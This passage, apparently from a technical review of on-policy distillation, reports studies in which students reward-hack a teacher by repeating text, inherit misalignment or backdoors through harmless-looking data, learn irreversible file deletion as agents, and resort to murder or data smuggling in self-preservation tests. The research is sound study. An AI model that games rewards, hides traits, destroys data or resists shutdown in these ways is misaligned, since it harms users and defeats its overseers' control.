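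This narrowing is expected from reverse KL, which lets a student ignore some of the teacher's options. Jin, Min and colleagues (2026), in *Entropy-Aware On-Policy Distillation of Language Models*, measured entropy, which is high when a model spreads its probability over many tokens. About 18.5% of the teacher's tokens were at high-entropy positions, compared with 6.8% of the distilled student's. Adding forward KL at positions where the teacher was uncertain raised the share of problems solved at least once in 8 attempts by 1.4 to 5.1 percentage points, and the largest student gained the most.

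### How a student can exploit its teacher

Thinking Machines call the reward "unhackable" because, they say, a low divergence always means behaviour to which the teacher assigns high probability. This is true of a student that matches the teacher at every prefix, since it would write what the teacher writes, including the teacher's faults. But a student partway through training can reach text that the teacher would never have started but would continue.

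For example, suppose the student has written "Let me check that again" ten times in a row. Language models predict repeated text with great confidence, so the teacher might give the next word of the eleventh repetition a probability of 99%, while the student gives it 60%. The reward is $\log(0.99/0.60) \approx +0.50$, so training makes the student more likely to keep repeating the sentence.

This seems to have happened in a run that Cui and colleagues studied. The student was Qwen3-1.7B-Base, the teacher was Qwen3-4B, and answers could be up to 8,192 tokens long. The table compares the two models' answers to the AIME problems.

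| | Teacher | Student before | Student after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 19.6% | 0.2% | 5.4% |
| Average length in tokens | 3,090 | 1,180 | 8,160 |
| Answers cut off at the limit | 2.1% | 4.1% | 99.4% |
| Answers with severe repetition | 0% | 4.2% | 38.0% |

The loss fell as smoothly as in a successful run, so a developer who watched only the loss would have missed the problem. But the flaw in the reward was visible before training began. When the researchers ranked the untrained student's answers by average reward, the top tenth were almost never correct and were unusually long and repetitive. In the successful run, which used a different teacher and student, the highest-reward answers were shorter and more often correct. Larger teachers, with 8 billion and 30 billion parameters, showed the same bias towards repetition.

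These long answers resemble the overrated cleaning answer, which was rare until fresh sampling made it common. The teacher's own text was almost never repetitive, so it did not reveal the problem. A model can write well and still be bad at scoring a weaker model's text, and on-policy distillation depends on the scoring.

Collapse also occurs outside competition mathematics. *Eliciting Weak-to-Strong Generalization with On-Policy Reverse Distillation* (2026) reports a run of ordinary on-policy distillation on logic puzzles about truth-tellers and liars. The student improved at first, collapsed midway through the run, then recovered but stayed below its teacher.

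### Feedback late in a long answer

As a student's answer gets longer, it resembles what the teacher would have written less and less. *Rethinking On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models* measured the effect by taking student answers longer than 16,000 tokens, cutting them at various points and having the teacher finish them. The teacher's accuracy was 37 percentage points higher than the student's when it took over after 1,000 tokens, but 2 points higher when it took over after 16,000.

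Some of that decline is unavoidable, because a teacher that takes over late has less of the answer left to change. In an experiment by Liu, Lou and colleagues, a 32-billion-parameter teacher also became less confident about the next token as the student's text grew longer, but it stayed much more confident on its own text.

When the teacher spreads its probability widely, plausible tokens have similar log-probabilities, which give little information about which token to prefer. If the teacher gave every token the same probability, the reward formula would give the highest reward to the tokens that the student considered least likely, and training would make the student's writing more random. This suggests that the remaining signal doesn't reinforce the student's existing habits, contrary to what Liu, Lou and colleagues argue.

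In *Rethinking On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models*, a run with answers of up to 15,000 tokens fits this second account. The student's entropy first rose sharply at the end of its answers, and the increase spread towards the beginning as training continued. Limits of 3,000 and 7,000 tokens gave the best results, while runs at 10,000 and 15,000 collapsed late in training.

Liu, Lou and colleagues tried to keep the student's text familiar to the teacher. Where the student is unsure of the next token, their method takes its eight likeliest candidates, checks how confident the teacher would be one token later, and gives a bonus to those that would leave the teacher confident. The average score of the 7-billion-parameter student rose by 2.57 points. The smaller student's accuracy on AIME 2026 rose from 30.0% to 34.9% with answers of up to 39,000 tokens, but fell from 32.9% to 27.5%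 at a limit of 3,000 tokens. When the researchers made the bonus ten times larger, the student exploited it by repeating itself, which kept the teacher confident but lowered accuracy.

### Training on problems that the student fails

Training only on problems that a student gets wrong may be less efficient than it seems, because most of the tokens in those answers may come after the first mistake, where the teacher's feedback is about how to continue from it. In the egg example, five of the ten tokens follow the error, and the teacher gives most of them high probability.

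*Correcting or Continuing?* tested this with a 1.7-billion-parameter student, a 4-billion-parameter teacher and 904 training problems on which the student was unreliable. All eight configurations lost accuracy, although the KL divergence kept falling. If gains and losses were equally likely, the probability of all eight results going in the same direction would be 0.0078. The same software improved a smaller student on easier problems from 43.6% to 48.2%, so a simple bug is unlikely to explain the losses.

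The evidence for harm is weaker than the p-value implies. Most of the configurations shared a student and a test of only 30 problems, so one baseline score that was high by chance could make several of them look worse at once. The untrained student scored from 40.0% to 46.7% when the researchers repeated the test, and three runs of one configuration changed accuracy by −20.0, −6.7 and 0.0 points. The successful control also used a different student and easier problems, so the cause is uncertain.

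In a separate measurement on 116 problems that the student didn't always solve, putting a worked solution in the prompt raised its accuracy by 26.9 points. This shows that the student wasn't simply too small, since it could use the information in a worked solution. The teacher's scores on its wrong answers did not supply that information.

### When a better teacher doesn't help

*Rethinking On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models* compared two teachers for the same 1.5-billion-parameter student. One was a copy of the student that had been through reinforcement learning, and the student closed more than 80% of the gap between them. The other had 7 billion parameters and scored slightly higher, but it had the same earlier training as the student and produced no improvement.

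The researchers then reversed the direction and used the copy trained with reinforcement learning as the student. It lost everything that reinforcement learning had added when its own earlier checkpoint was the teacher. It fell to almost the same level when the teacher was the 7-billion-parameter model, even though that model scored higher than the student. On-policy distillation trains the student to write like the teacher, whatever the teacher's benchmark score, and can erase the student's earlier gains from training.

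Thinking Machines used the same effect to restore a model's ability to follow instructions. They trained Qwen3-8B on a mixture of company documents and chat data, which lowered its instruction-following score from 85% to 79%. On-policy distillation from the original Qwen3-8B, using ordinary chat prompts, brought the score back to 83%. The model also kept its knowledge of the documents, with its score on a test of them rising from 36% to 41%, probably because the chat prompts didn't cover the documents and so the distillation didn't overwrite that knowledge.

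Distillation can fail even when the teacher's rewards distinguish correct whole answers from incorrect ones. A correct answer had a higher average reward than an incorrect one about 75% of the time with the unsuccessful 7-billion-parameter teacher, compared with 73% for the successful teacher. The researchers suggest that the larger teacher's rewards on individual tokens pull the student in conflicting directions and cancel out, but they haven't tested this.

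### Repairs that bring back the teacher's text

Most proposed fixes either keep the student's worst text out of training or add text from the teacher. Cui and colleagues tried both on their collapsed run. Ignoring every answer that hit the length limit raised average accuracy on four exams from 10.2% to 13.2%, even though it left only about 10% of the answers for training. With an 8-billion-parameter teacher, the gain was 0.5 points. Starting from a student already trained with SFT avoided the collapse and reached 16.4%.

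*Rethinking On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models* describes one way to get that kind of start. The student first trained with SFT on 200,000 answers from the teacher, then with on-policy distillation on about 30,000 other prompts. It did better throughout than a student that skipped SFT. But it also trained on far more data, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the gain came from a better match with the teacher.

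Xing, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Trust Region On-Policy Distillation*, mix the two kinds of text within a single run. They start from the problem that one token can dominate an update. If the student gives a token 30% and the teacher gives it one in a billion, the reward is −19.5, far larger than the rewards for ordinary tokens. Their method keeps the usual reward for a token with probability

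$$\min\left(\frac{\pi_T(y_t)}{\pi_S(y_t)},\, 1\right)$$

and otherwise replaces it with forward KL over the teacher's 64 most likely tokens. In the egg example, the first "34" would keep its usual reward less than 1% of the time. In the other cases, the update would raise "36" directly.

At the start of training, the teacher also writes the opening of each answer and the student continues from there. The openings get shorter as training proceeds, and by the end the student writes the whole answer. Average accuracy on three mathematics exams was 46.8% with ordinary on-policy distillation, 49.0% with the new treatment of unlikely tokens, and 49.9% when the teacher-written openings were added to that treatment. On GPQA-Diamond, which tests a skill outside the training data, ordinary on-policy distillation on mathematics lowered the student's score from 34.2% to 28.0%, while the new method raised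 it to 36.2%.

### What the teacher's own text reveals

Liu, Wei and Zimmert (2026), in *Reverse-KL Policy Distillation*, explain mathematically why the teacher's text can be so useful. In their setting, a learner has to pick a student $\hat{\pi}$ from a finite set $\Pi$ after seeing $n$ responses. Let $L(\pi)$ be the reverse KL divergence between a student and the teacher over whole responses, and $L^*$ the lowest value in the set. They look for guarantees of the form

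$$L(\hat{\pi}) \le C_1 L^* + C_2\, \frac{\log(|\Pi|/\delta)}{n}$$

that hold with probability at least $1-\delta$. The first term is the price of having no student that can copy the teacher exactly. The second shrinks as data accumulates, and $C_2$ determines how much data the learner needs.

Assume that no student gives any response more than $e^B$ times the teacher's probability. If the teacher reveals its full probabilities at every position, the best possible $C_2$ is proportional to $B$, whoever writes the text. If it reveals only the probability of the token that was written, the teacher's text still achieves this. With the student's text, $C_2$ can be larger by a factor of roughly

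$$\min(|\mathcal{A}|,\, |\Pi|,\, e^B)$$

where $|\mathcal{A}|$ is the number of possible tokens.

A simple example shows where the extra factor comes from. Suppose the teacher gives 90% of its probability to one of 1,000 tokens and spreads the rest evenly. A student that picks a wrong token learns that the teacher gives it about 0.01%, which rules out only that token. If the student guesses at random without repeats, it needs about 500 tries on average to find the teacher's most likely token. A single token written by the teacher has a 90% chance of being that token.

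Liu, Wei and Zimmert also show that some on-policy methods fail even with full probabilities. Suppose a bad student often visits a prefix that a good student would almost never reach, and the good student would do badly there. A method that compares the two on the bad student's text will rank the bad student higher, and will then keep collecting the same misleading text. They fix this by giving less weight to prefixes that the student being evaluated would seldom reach, and by capping how much any one response can count.

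The theory describes worst cases, and the proposed algorithm keeps a separate weight for every possible student, which is impractical for a neural network. Real students also rarely start by guessing at random. In *Rethinking On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models*, the tokens that both models ranked among their most likely held 97% to 99% of the probability in the successful run. Scoring only the token the student sampled worked about as well there as using its 64 most likely tokens.

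## Misalignment passed from teacher to student

Distillation trains a student to match its teacher, so the student can pick up the teacher's faults along with its abilities. Several studies from 2026 show that removing harmful responses before training isn't enough to prevent this, because a harmful tendency can reach the student through text that looks harmless. The problem remains even in on-policy distillation, where the student writes all the text itself.

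### Owls in number sequences

In subliminal learning, a student model picks up a teacher's trait from data that shows no sign of it. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (Blank, Bhatia and colleagues, 2026) describes the original experiment by Cloud and colleagues, in which a teacher instructed to love owls wrote sequences of numbers. A copy of the same model, without the instruction, was trained on those numbers with SFT and came to prefer owls too. Students also became misaligned after training on numbers, code or reasoning from a misaligned teacher. The effect appeared mainly when teacher and student had started as the same model.

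The owl data is on-model but off-policy, like the answers a model writes when told to talk like a pirate, except that nobody could guess the instruction from reading the numbers.

### Why a small step moves the student towards its teacher

Cloud and colleagues explain the effect by the shared starting point. A simple version of the argument applies to distillation. Let the student start at parameters $\theta_0$ and the teacher be at $\theta_0 + \Delta$, where $\Delta$ is the small change that gave the teacher its trait. Near $\theta_0$, the KL divergence between student and teacher at one prefix is approximately

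$$\tfrac{1}{2}\,(\theta - \theta_0 - \Delta)^\top F\,(\theta - \theta_0 - \Delta)$$

The matrix $F$, called the Fisher information, measures how strongly the next-token probabilities at that prefix respond to changes in the parameters. A gradient step of size $\eta$ from $\theta_0$ changes the student's parameters by $\eta F \Delta$. The overlap between this step and the teacher's own change is

$$\Delta \cdot (\eta F \Delta) = \eta\,\Delta^\top F \Delta \ge 0$$

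The overlap can't be negative, and it is zero only if the two models make the same predictions at that prefix, to this approximation. The formula doesn't include the text's topic or author. SFT on the teacher's tokens, off-policy distillation and on-policy distillation all give this step on average at a given prefix. They differ in how noisy the step is and in which prefixes they train on.

The argument covers only a small first step, and a step towards the teacher doesn't necessarily produce any particular trait. It also fails if the models started from different parameters, because their parameters then differ too much for the approximation to hold.

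Blank and colleagues found that the teacher's instruction acts much like a steering vector, a fixed direction added to the model's internal activations, and that training on the numbers gives the student a similar vector. Undoing the student's shift along that direction removed more than half of the acquired preference. They also reported that subliminal learning needs an adaptive optimizer, which scales the update for each parameter separately, and occurs only when training is restricted to a small set of added weights. Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) dispute both claims in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, where they report transfer with plain gradient descent on all of a small model's parameters.

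Their results also show that a shared starting point helps but isn't necessary. With number sequences and small Pythia models, 97% of students that shared the teacher's base model came to favour the target animal more than any control student did. When the initial parameters and the order of the pretraining data both differed, 19% did, and their typical gain was 0.8 percentage points, compared with 35.3 when the base model was shared. On-policy distillation transferred traits between different models more easily. A preference for bears passed from teacher to student in 26 of 30 pairs of different models, although the researchers had screened the students' text for references to the animal. These were small models without instruction training, and most of the traits were preferences for animals.

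### Three ways to learn from a misaligned teacher

Askin, Ustaomeroglu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods*, tested whether misalignment passes from teacher to student. They trained each teacher with SFT on 4,100 bad answers of one kind, such as medical advice or critiques of sports tips. In one example, a user who feels well after nine months on an antidepressant asks about stopping, and the answer is to go ahead. Such training causes emergent misalignment, in which the model also gives harmful answers on subjects outside the training data.

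Each student started as the original, aligned model and trained on 240 prompts covering 29 subjects, with about five responses per prompt. Training used one of three methods: SFT on the teacher's text, off-policy distillation on the same text with the teacher's full probabilities, or on-policy distillation with only the teacher's probability for each token the student sampled.

An AI judge, Gemini 2.5 Flash, first removed any teacher response that scored below 60 out of 100 for either alignment or coherence. In the final tests, a response counted as misaligned if it scored below 30 for alignment and above 50 for coherence. The judge agreed with a human annotator on 88% to 96% of a sample, depending on the type of task.

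The table shows results for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, averaged over four teachers. The teachers gave misaligned answers 83.3% of the time, and the original model did so 6.7% of the time. The runs in the last column used competition mathematics problems from the MATH dataset instead of the 240 prompts.

| Training | Varied prompts | Mathematics problems |
|---|---|---|
| SFT on the teacher's text | 57.6% | 25.6% |
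| On-policy distillation | 67.2% | 24.5% |
| Off-policy distillation | 71.5% | 31.8% |

On-policy distillation closed 79% of the gap between the original model and the teachers. It passed on slightly less misalignment than off-policy distillation here, but the order isn't reliable. It reversed with teachers from all 12 combinations of subject and task, where the average was 41.2% for on-policy distillation, 39.9% for off-policy distillation and 29.8% for SFT.

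These comparisons change both who writes the text and how much feedback the student gets, since the off-policy student gets the teacher's full probabilities and the on-policy student gets one number per token. A further experiment changed only who wrote the text. The aligned student wrote its responses once, before training, and was then trained to match the misaligned teacher's full probabilities on them. About as much misalignment passed to the student as when the teacher had written the text.

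Sampling from the student therefore fixes the mismatch in prefixes, but it gives no general protection from a bad teacher. Askin and colleagues suggest that it may even strengthen a bad teacher's influence, because the feedback then applies to text that the student is likely to write.

### What the text contributes

In on-policy distillation, the student became misaligned by learning from the teacher's scores on acceptable answers. The researchers tested whether the method was only amplifying harmful answers that the student already wrote occasionally, as GRPO can do when a judge overrates a rare response. They had the judge screen the student's samples during training and drop the misaligned ones before each update, which left 80% to 85% of the samples. Llama's misalignment rate was 39.6% with the filter and 39.3% without it, and the results for two other models were similarly close.

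However, the 240 prompts were more closely related to the harm than number sequences are. They asked for the same four kinds of task as the tests, and a third of them left obvious room for a harmful reply, such as "I've had enough of my husband. What should I do?" The mathematics problems are a better test of unrelated data. They supplied more than six times as many responses, and training on them took about twice as many updates, yet far less misalignment passed to the student. This is probably because an aligned and a misaligned model make similar predictions for most of the tokens in an algebra solution, which makes $\Delta^\top F \Delta$ small in the formula above.

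Even so, 24.5% is well above the original 6.7%. In another run, the misaligned teacher scored the dataset's reference solutions, which neither model had written. The student still reached 21.8%, compared with 28.0% when the solutions were the teacher's and the problems came from the same set.

Askin and colleagues conclude that the teacher determines the direction of transfer and the data determines how much transfer occurs. The clearest evidence comes from runs in which one misaligned model wrote the text and another, the teacher, scored it. In one run, the teacher had been misaligned on medical tutoring and the text came from a model misaligned on sports summaries. The Qwen3-14B student gave misaligned answers to 61.5% of medical tutoring questions, close to the 65.2% it reached with the teacher's own text. When the two models swapped roles, the rate was 5.0%.

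The division between the teacher's role and the text's isn't exact. In the step $\eta F \Delta$, the teacher determines $\Delta$ and the text determines $F$, but $F$ can weight some parts of $\Delta$ more heavily than others as well as shrink the whole. The experiments also used only models of 7 to 14 billion parameters, and the teacher and student always had the same starting point, the most favourable condition for transfer.

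### An aligned teacher restores alignment

The same process can also reverse misalignment. Askin and colleagues used the original model as the teacher for students they had misaligned, with the same 240 prompts and no filtering. All three channels brought misalignment back to about the original level. With off-policy distillation, for example, average misalignment in one set of Llama students fell from 75.3% to 0.4%.

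They then replaced the harmless text with 800 of the harmful examples that had misaligned the student through SFT. The rate still fell, to 3.3% for Llama and from 70.1% to 0.4% for Qwen3-14B, because this time the student matched the aligned teacher's probabilities at each position. For example, where the text said that the patient could simply stop taking the pills, the student learned how unlikely the teacher was to continue that way.

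Aligned teachers fully restored aligned behaviour in their students, whereas misaligned teachers made theirs only partly misaligned. The researchers suggest that extensive safety training before the experiment made the aligned behaviour easier to restore. Filtering the misaligned teachers' text may also have limited the transfer, but the on-policy students fell short of their teachers even without a filter. Repairing a model this way requires a teacher known to be sound, such as a checkpoint from before the model became misaligned. A model with a backdoor can't be repaired with its own outputs, since *Beyond Owls* (2026) found that even number sequences can pass a backdoor on.

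### When the student's own text does help

Piskorz and colleagues found one trait that on-policy distillation did not pass on. They told a 3-billion-parameter teacher to write only in Spanish and distilled it into a smaller student on science questions. The student began writing in Spanish when it trained on the teacher's text, but continued writing in English when it trained on its own text with reverse KL. A teacher given half a sentence in English will often finish it in English despite the instruction. The student also can't get a reward for a Spanish opening if it never samples one. Bad judgement is harder to keep from passing to the student, probably because it affects many small choices within ordinary English sentences.

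Using the student's own text for training may also weaken transfer between model families. In *Imprinting*, Tang and Yen (2026) trained one version of Qwen3-32B to accept harm to people when that served its objective and another to avoid such harm. Both versions then taught smaller models using ordinary reasoning and knowledge questions. The table shows how often the students avoided the harmful option in later workplace dilemmas.

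| Student and method | Harm-accepting teacher | Harm-avoiding teacher | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, SFT | 31.0% | 58.7% | 27.7 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, on-policy distillation | 28.4% | 35.8% | 7.4 |
| Granite-4.1-8B, SFT | 28.1% | 51.5% | 23.5 |
| Granite-4.1-8B, on-policy distillation | 33.4% | 42.5% | 9.1 |

Here SFT passed on more of the teacher's disposition than on-policy distillation did, the opposite of what Askin and colleagues found with matched models. Tang and Yen didn't design their runs to compare the two methods, so the difference is only suggestive. After SFT on the harm-accepting teacher's text, DPO on general safety data made the students more careful, but still less careful than the unmodified teacher's students were after the same DPO.

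### Agents that learn to delete

In *Subliminal Transfer of Unsafe Behaviors in AI Agent Distillation*, Dang, Xie and Younis (2026) studied models that act through software tools. They trained a Llama-3.1-8B teacher to delete files and accounts, then had it write 400 plans for harmless tasks, such as listing records. They discarded every plan that named a destructive tool or contained a word like "remove" or "purge", and trained a student on the rest with SFT. The student chose a destructive action first on 35.5% of ambiguous tasks, compared with 1.2% for the original model.

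The teacher's preference for deletion accounted for only part of that increase. A control student whose teacher had learned reversible actions in the same format reached 6.9%, and another whose teacher had trained on random harmless tasks reached 16.4%. Dang and colleagues think that all these students learned from the short plans to commit to an action immediately. When agents could investigate first and their actions took effect, the student of the deletion-preferring teacher irreversibly destroyed something in 33.9% of runs, compared with 11.2% for the reversible-action control and 6.4% for the original model.

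The size of the effect is very uncertain, because three training runs on the ambiguous tasks gave 59.8%, 8.8% and 37.8%. The study also tested only off-policy training. Its most useful warning is that the set of tasks left after filtering could itself carry information about the teacher, which an auditor who reads one plan at a time would miss. The filter removed between 39% and 84% of the biased teacher's plans and almost none of the controls'. Larger models still picked up the bias when the filter kept most of the data, so the selection of tasks can't be the whole explanation.

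### A trait in the judge's scores

GRPO gives the student even less information than on-policy distillation, since a judge returns one number for each response. Kim and Choi (2026), in *Subliminal Reinforcement Learning*, had small students write lists of numbers or invented words. The judge was a copy of the student's base model with a preference for one animal, and it rewarded each list according to the probability it assigned to the text. The student's preference shifted towards that animal in 17 of the 48 versions of the experiment. When the researchers removed only the part of the reward that differed between judges with different preferred animals, the shift disappeared.

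A typical shift changed the relative probability of two animal names by about 7% and seldom altered the student's answers. Kim and Choi detected no transfer in any single version when the judge came from another model family.

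## Loss of reasoning ability when safety data comes from outside the model

Training a model to refuse harmful requests can make it worse at mathematics, science and programming, even when the safety data contains nothing about those subjects. Researchers call this loss the safety tax. The best-supported cause is training on text written by another model, because the model being trained picks up the other model's way of reasoning and reasons less well that way. Training on the model's own answers does less damage, but it can still cause forgetting once the model has changed from the version that wrote them. It is less clear whether generating new answers during training reduces the safety tax further, because two groups that compared the same methods got different results.

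### Forgetting during fine-tuning

The safety tax is a case of forgetting, in which training on one task lowers a model's performance on others. In *SFT-as-Context Mitigates Forgetting in Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026), SFT on particular subjects lowered scores for general abilities by an average of 33.2 percentage points. After SFT on nutrition, Qwen3-8B acknowledged queries that weren't about food only 10.7% of the time, compared with 99.6% before. Another model's accuracy in mathematics rose from 40.6% to 65.0%, but the model stopped following formatting instructions. In one case it solved a polynomial problem correctly but wrote the answer with a capital R when the prompt required lower case.

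How much a student model forgets depends partly on which model wrote its training data. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026) trained two smaller models on solutions from Qwen3-32B. Google's Gemma-3-12B-IT got worse on a much wider range of tests than Qwen3-14B-Base, which is from the same family as the teacher. On GPQA-Diamond, a science test, the Qwen student beat the models trained with reinforcement learning, so supervised fine-tuning on a teacher's text doesn't always cause forgetting.

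### Why on-policy training stays close to the original model

Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025), in *RL's Razor*, trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model on mathematics, science questions and tool use, with either SFT or GRPO. They ran each method with dozens of settings to compare models that had learned the new task equally well. The GRPO models kept almost all their earlier abilities. The better the SFT models did on the new task, the more of their earlier abilities they lost, and the loss was steepest for mathematics. GRPO had no KL penalty in these runs, so the penalty can't explain the difference.

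Their explanation is that many different policies can solve the same task, and on-policy training tends to find one with a low KL divergence from the original model. Suppose a model complies with a harmful request about 90% of the time, refuses in one sentence 8% of the time and refuses with an explanation 2% of the time. There are many ways a developer could turn it into a model that always refuses. The table gives each new policy's KL divergence from the original, averaged over the new policy's responses.

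| New policy | KL from the original |
|---|---|
| Keeps the two refusals in their original ratio of 4 to 1 | 2.30 |
| Always refuses in one sentence | 2.53 |
| Always refuses with an explanation | 3.91 |
| Always refuses in another model's words, which the original wrote 0.01% of the time | 9.21 |

On-policy training can only reinforce refusals that the model already writes, and it samples the common ones most often, so it usually ends near the top of the table. SFT can end in any row, depending on its dataset.

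Shenfeld and colleagues propose that forgetting depends on a single quantity, which a developer can measure without testing any old abilities:

$$\mathbb{E}_{x}\left[\text{KL}(\pi_0(\cdot \mid x)\,\|\,\pi(\cdot \mid x))\right]$$

Here $\pi_0$ is the original model, $\pi$ is the trained one, and $x$ is a prompt from the new task. This divergence averages over the original model's responses, which is the opposite direction from the one in the table. The researchers tested the idea on a small image network that had learned to recognize digits and clothing. They then trained it to tell even digits from odd ones, accepting any even label for an even digit. A simple curve in the KL divergence explained 96% of the variation in how much the network forgot about clothing, regardless of the training method. For the language models, it explained 71%.

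The image task was simple enough for the researchers to calculate which perfectly accurate labels lay closest to the original network. SFT on those labels caused less forgetting than reinforcement learning did. On-policy sampling is therefore one way to find a nearby solution, and a developer who could find one another way wouldn't need it. Nobody can calculate the nearest solution directly for language models. The researchers also checked whether GRPO causes less forgetting because it makes bad answers less likely, which SFT doesn't do. An on-policy method that only reinforced correct answers also stayed close to the original model, so training against bad answers wasn't necessary.

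### Refreshing the model's own answers

Chen, Razin and colleagues (2025), in *Retaining by Doing*, agree that on-policy data reduces forgetting, but in their experiments KL divergence did not always predict how much a model forgot. They trained four Llama and Qwen models on one task at a time and measured the average drop in score on the other tasks, including two safety tests. When they trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on general knowledge questions, SFT on answers from a 70-billion-parameter Llama model raised its score by 11.1 points but lowered its average on the other tasks by 38.5 points. GRPO raised the score by 14.6 points with no average drop on the other tasks. Training with REINFORCE, an older and simpler on-policy algorithm, produced smaller gains but just as little forgetting.

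The researchers then varied when the training answers were generated. In one version of SFT, the initial model answered all the prompts once and was trained on its correct answers. This still caused severe forgetting, even though the model had written the answers itself. In another version, the current model wrote new answers at the start of each epoch (one pass through the prompts). With this version, the model learned the task about as well as with SFT on the larger model's answers, or better, with little or no forgetting.

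The comparison is good evidence about stale text, because the student wrote the answers in both versions and the loss was the same. However, in later epochs the refreshed answers come from a model that has already improved, so they may be better as well as newer. The researchers ran the comparison on only two Qwen models and two tasks. When the learning rate, which sets the size of each update, was ten times smaller, the model trained on its stale answers forgot less, but it never learned the new task as well, even after ten epochs.

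Chen and colleagues explain the result with a simulation in which one bell curve stands for old knowledge and another for the new task. Minimizing forward KL, as SFT does, took probability away from the old curve to cover the new one. Minimizing reverse KL left the old curve mostly unchanged. *Learning Style, Forgetting Semantics* (2026) points out that the two runs also had different targets, because the forward run fitted only the new data and the reverse run fitted a mixture that included the old behaviour. The simulation therefore doesn't show that the direction of KL alone causes forgetting.

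Forgetting can occur even without a new task. When Thinking Machines trained a model on its own unselected samples, the model's ability to follow instructions declined at every learning rate large enough to be useful. Gradually lowering the learning rate during training stopped the decline but didn't reverse it.

Training Qwen3-8B on company documents alone lowered its instruction-following score from 85% to 45%. Adding chat answers to the training data prevented most of this loss. Answers from Qwen3-8B itself prevented more of it than answers from the larger Qwen3-32B, but no proportion of chat data fully preserved the original score.

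### Reasoning in another model's style

In 2026, researchers trained various Qwen, Llama and DeepSeek student models on other models' answers to Alpaca, a set of everyday chat prompts. The teachers ranged from an 8-billion-parameter Llama model to Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5. Most students kept their scores on instruction following and on multiple-choice questions answered with a single token, but some became much worse at competition mathematics, especially at the harder problems, which require long chains of reasoning. Removing the few mathematics questions from Alpaca made no difference.

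The researchers considered four explanations:

- **The student imitates a less able teacher.** This may contribute, but Qwen students also got worse when they learned from Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, which are stronger than they are.
- **Improbable text pushes the parameters in erratic directions.** The damage was only weakly related to how improbable the student found the teacher's text. Lists of numbers from the small Llama model were more improbable than its chat answers and did much less harm.
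- **Training adds noise to the parameters.** To test this, the researchers mixed the student's own answers, marked "mode A" in the prompt, with the teacher's, marked "mode B". Afterwards the student reasoned badly in mode B and normally in mode A, which general noise wouldn't allow.
- **The student adopts a style of reasoning that it isn't good at.** A model's style includes the order of its steps, its habits of checking and the way it lays out a calculation. Reinforcement learning has trained the student to solve problems in its own style and in no other.

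Several results support the last explanation. Qwen models usually lay out mathematics with headings and formulas, but they stopped doing so after training on Llama's chat answers. When a damaged student's response began with a few lines from the original Qwen model, its performance recovered much faster than a Llama model's with the same opening. Reasoning models also kept their abilities if they trained only on the teacher's final answers, with their own reasoning switched off during training and back on for the test.

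The most persuasive result is that a small amount of SFT on chat answers the student had written before the damage usually restored its mathematics scores, although those answers had nothing to do with mathematics. Such a small amount of data could hardly teach mathematics from scratch, so the ability must have survived. Researchers use the same kind of brief retraining to repair a model after they remove a backdoor. However, when the researchers updated all the parameters of a 70-billion-parameter Llama student, it recovered only in part, and GRPO did not repair damaged students consistently.

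The same researchers also trained students on their own pirate answers, which are off-policy but on-model. This did little or no harm, except on the instruction-following test, which penalizes pirate talk directly. This seems to conflict with what Chen and colleagues found when they trained models on their own stale answers. But those runs changed the model enough for it to gain a new ability, while learning to talk like a pirate may require only a small change.

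### Mixing in the model's own answers

If an unfamiliar style causes the loss, a student that keeps practising its own style should keep its abilities. De la Fuente and Conmy (2026) tried this on a realistic piece of alignment training in *Shared SFT Lessons Across Alignment, Model Organisms, and Toy Models*. To make Qwen3-32B less attached to its own survival, earlier researchers had trained it on reasoning and answers in which Claude Opus applied a philosophy of impermanence to many subjects. The test measured how often the model resorted to murder or smuggled out data in simulated scenarios.

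The table shows the results when de la Fuente and Conmy varied the training data. "General answers" means answers to everyday instructions unrelated to the philosophy.

| Training data | GPQA-Diamond | Murder or smuggling |
|---|---|---|
| None | 70% | 40–46% |
| Claude's philosophical answers | 48% | 2–3% |
| The same, mixed with Qwen's general answers | 69% | 4% |
| The same, mixed with Claude Sonnet's general answers | 39% | 1% |
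| The same, followed by Qwen's general answers | 71% | 41% |
| Philosophical answers that Qwen wrote itself | 61% | 12% |

Training the model on Claude's answers produced the desired behaviour but lowered its score on science questions by 22 points. Part of the drop came from responses that never reached an answer. In one run, the trained model gave a final answer to about 71% of the questions, compared with 98% for the original model.

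Adding about 3,000 of Qwen's own answers to general prompts, which made up 23% of the training examples, restored nearly all of the lost reasoning ability. Claude Sonnet's answers to the same prompts did not help, so the benefit came from who wrote the answers, not from the extra variety. When Qwen was trained on its own answers after the philosophical training instead of during it, its science score recovered but it went back to murder and smuggling. Repairing a model's reasoning after alignment training can therefore undo that training.

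Training a model on its own text can also reduce its reasoning ability, as the last row shows. Qwen wrote the philosophical answers itself, but training on them still lowered its science score by 9 points and changed its behaviour less. De la Fuente and Conmy also tried excluding from the loss the 5% of Claude's tokens to which Qwen assigned the lowest probability. This raised the score from 48% to 63% and kept misbehaviour at 4%, so a small share of the tokens probably causes much of the drop in score. The rows come from different batches of tests, and the Sonnet result comes from one training run.

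Some outside text can still be useful. In *Rethinking "RL Generalizes, SFT Memorizes"* (2026), SFT data from a version of the student trained with reinforcement learning could work better than data from a stronger model, Qwen3-14B, but the best results on general reasoning came from mixing 70% of the former with 30% of the latter.

### SafeChain and ThinkSafe

Reasoning models often need further safety training, because the reinforcement learning that improves their problem solving can weaken their refusals. SafeChain is a dataset of about 40,000 safe responses, with reasoning, to harmful and harmless prompts. A larger DeepSeek model wrote the responses, so they are both off-policy and off-model for the smaller models trained on them with SFT.

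Lee, Park and colleagues (2026), in *THINKSAFE*, have the student answer the same prompts itself. Simply sampling its answers wouldn't work well, because it complies with many of the harmful requests. They therefore use four steps:

1. Before each harmful prompt, they add an instruction such as "The following prompt is harmful. You should refuse to answer the prompt."
2. The student writes a response with its full reasoning. It answers harmless prompts without any added instruction.
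3. Llama Guard, a model that classifies text as safe or unsafe, removes the unsafe responses.
4. The student trains on the rest with SFT, and the prompts no longer contain the instruction.

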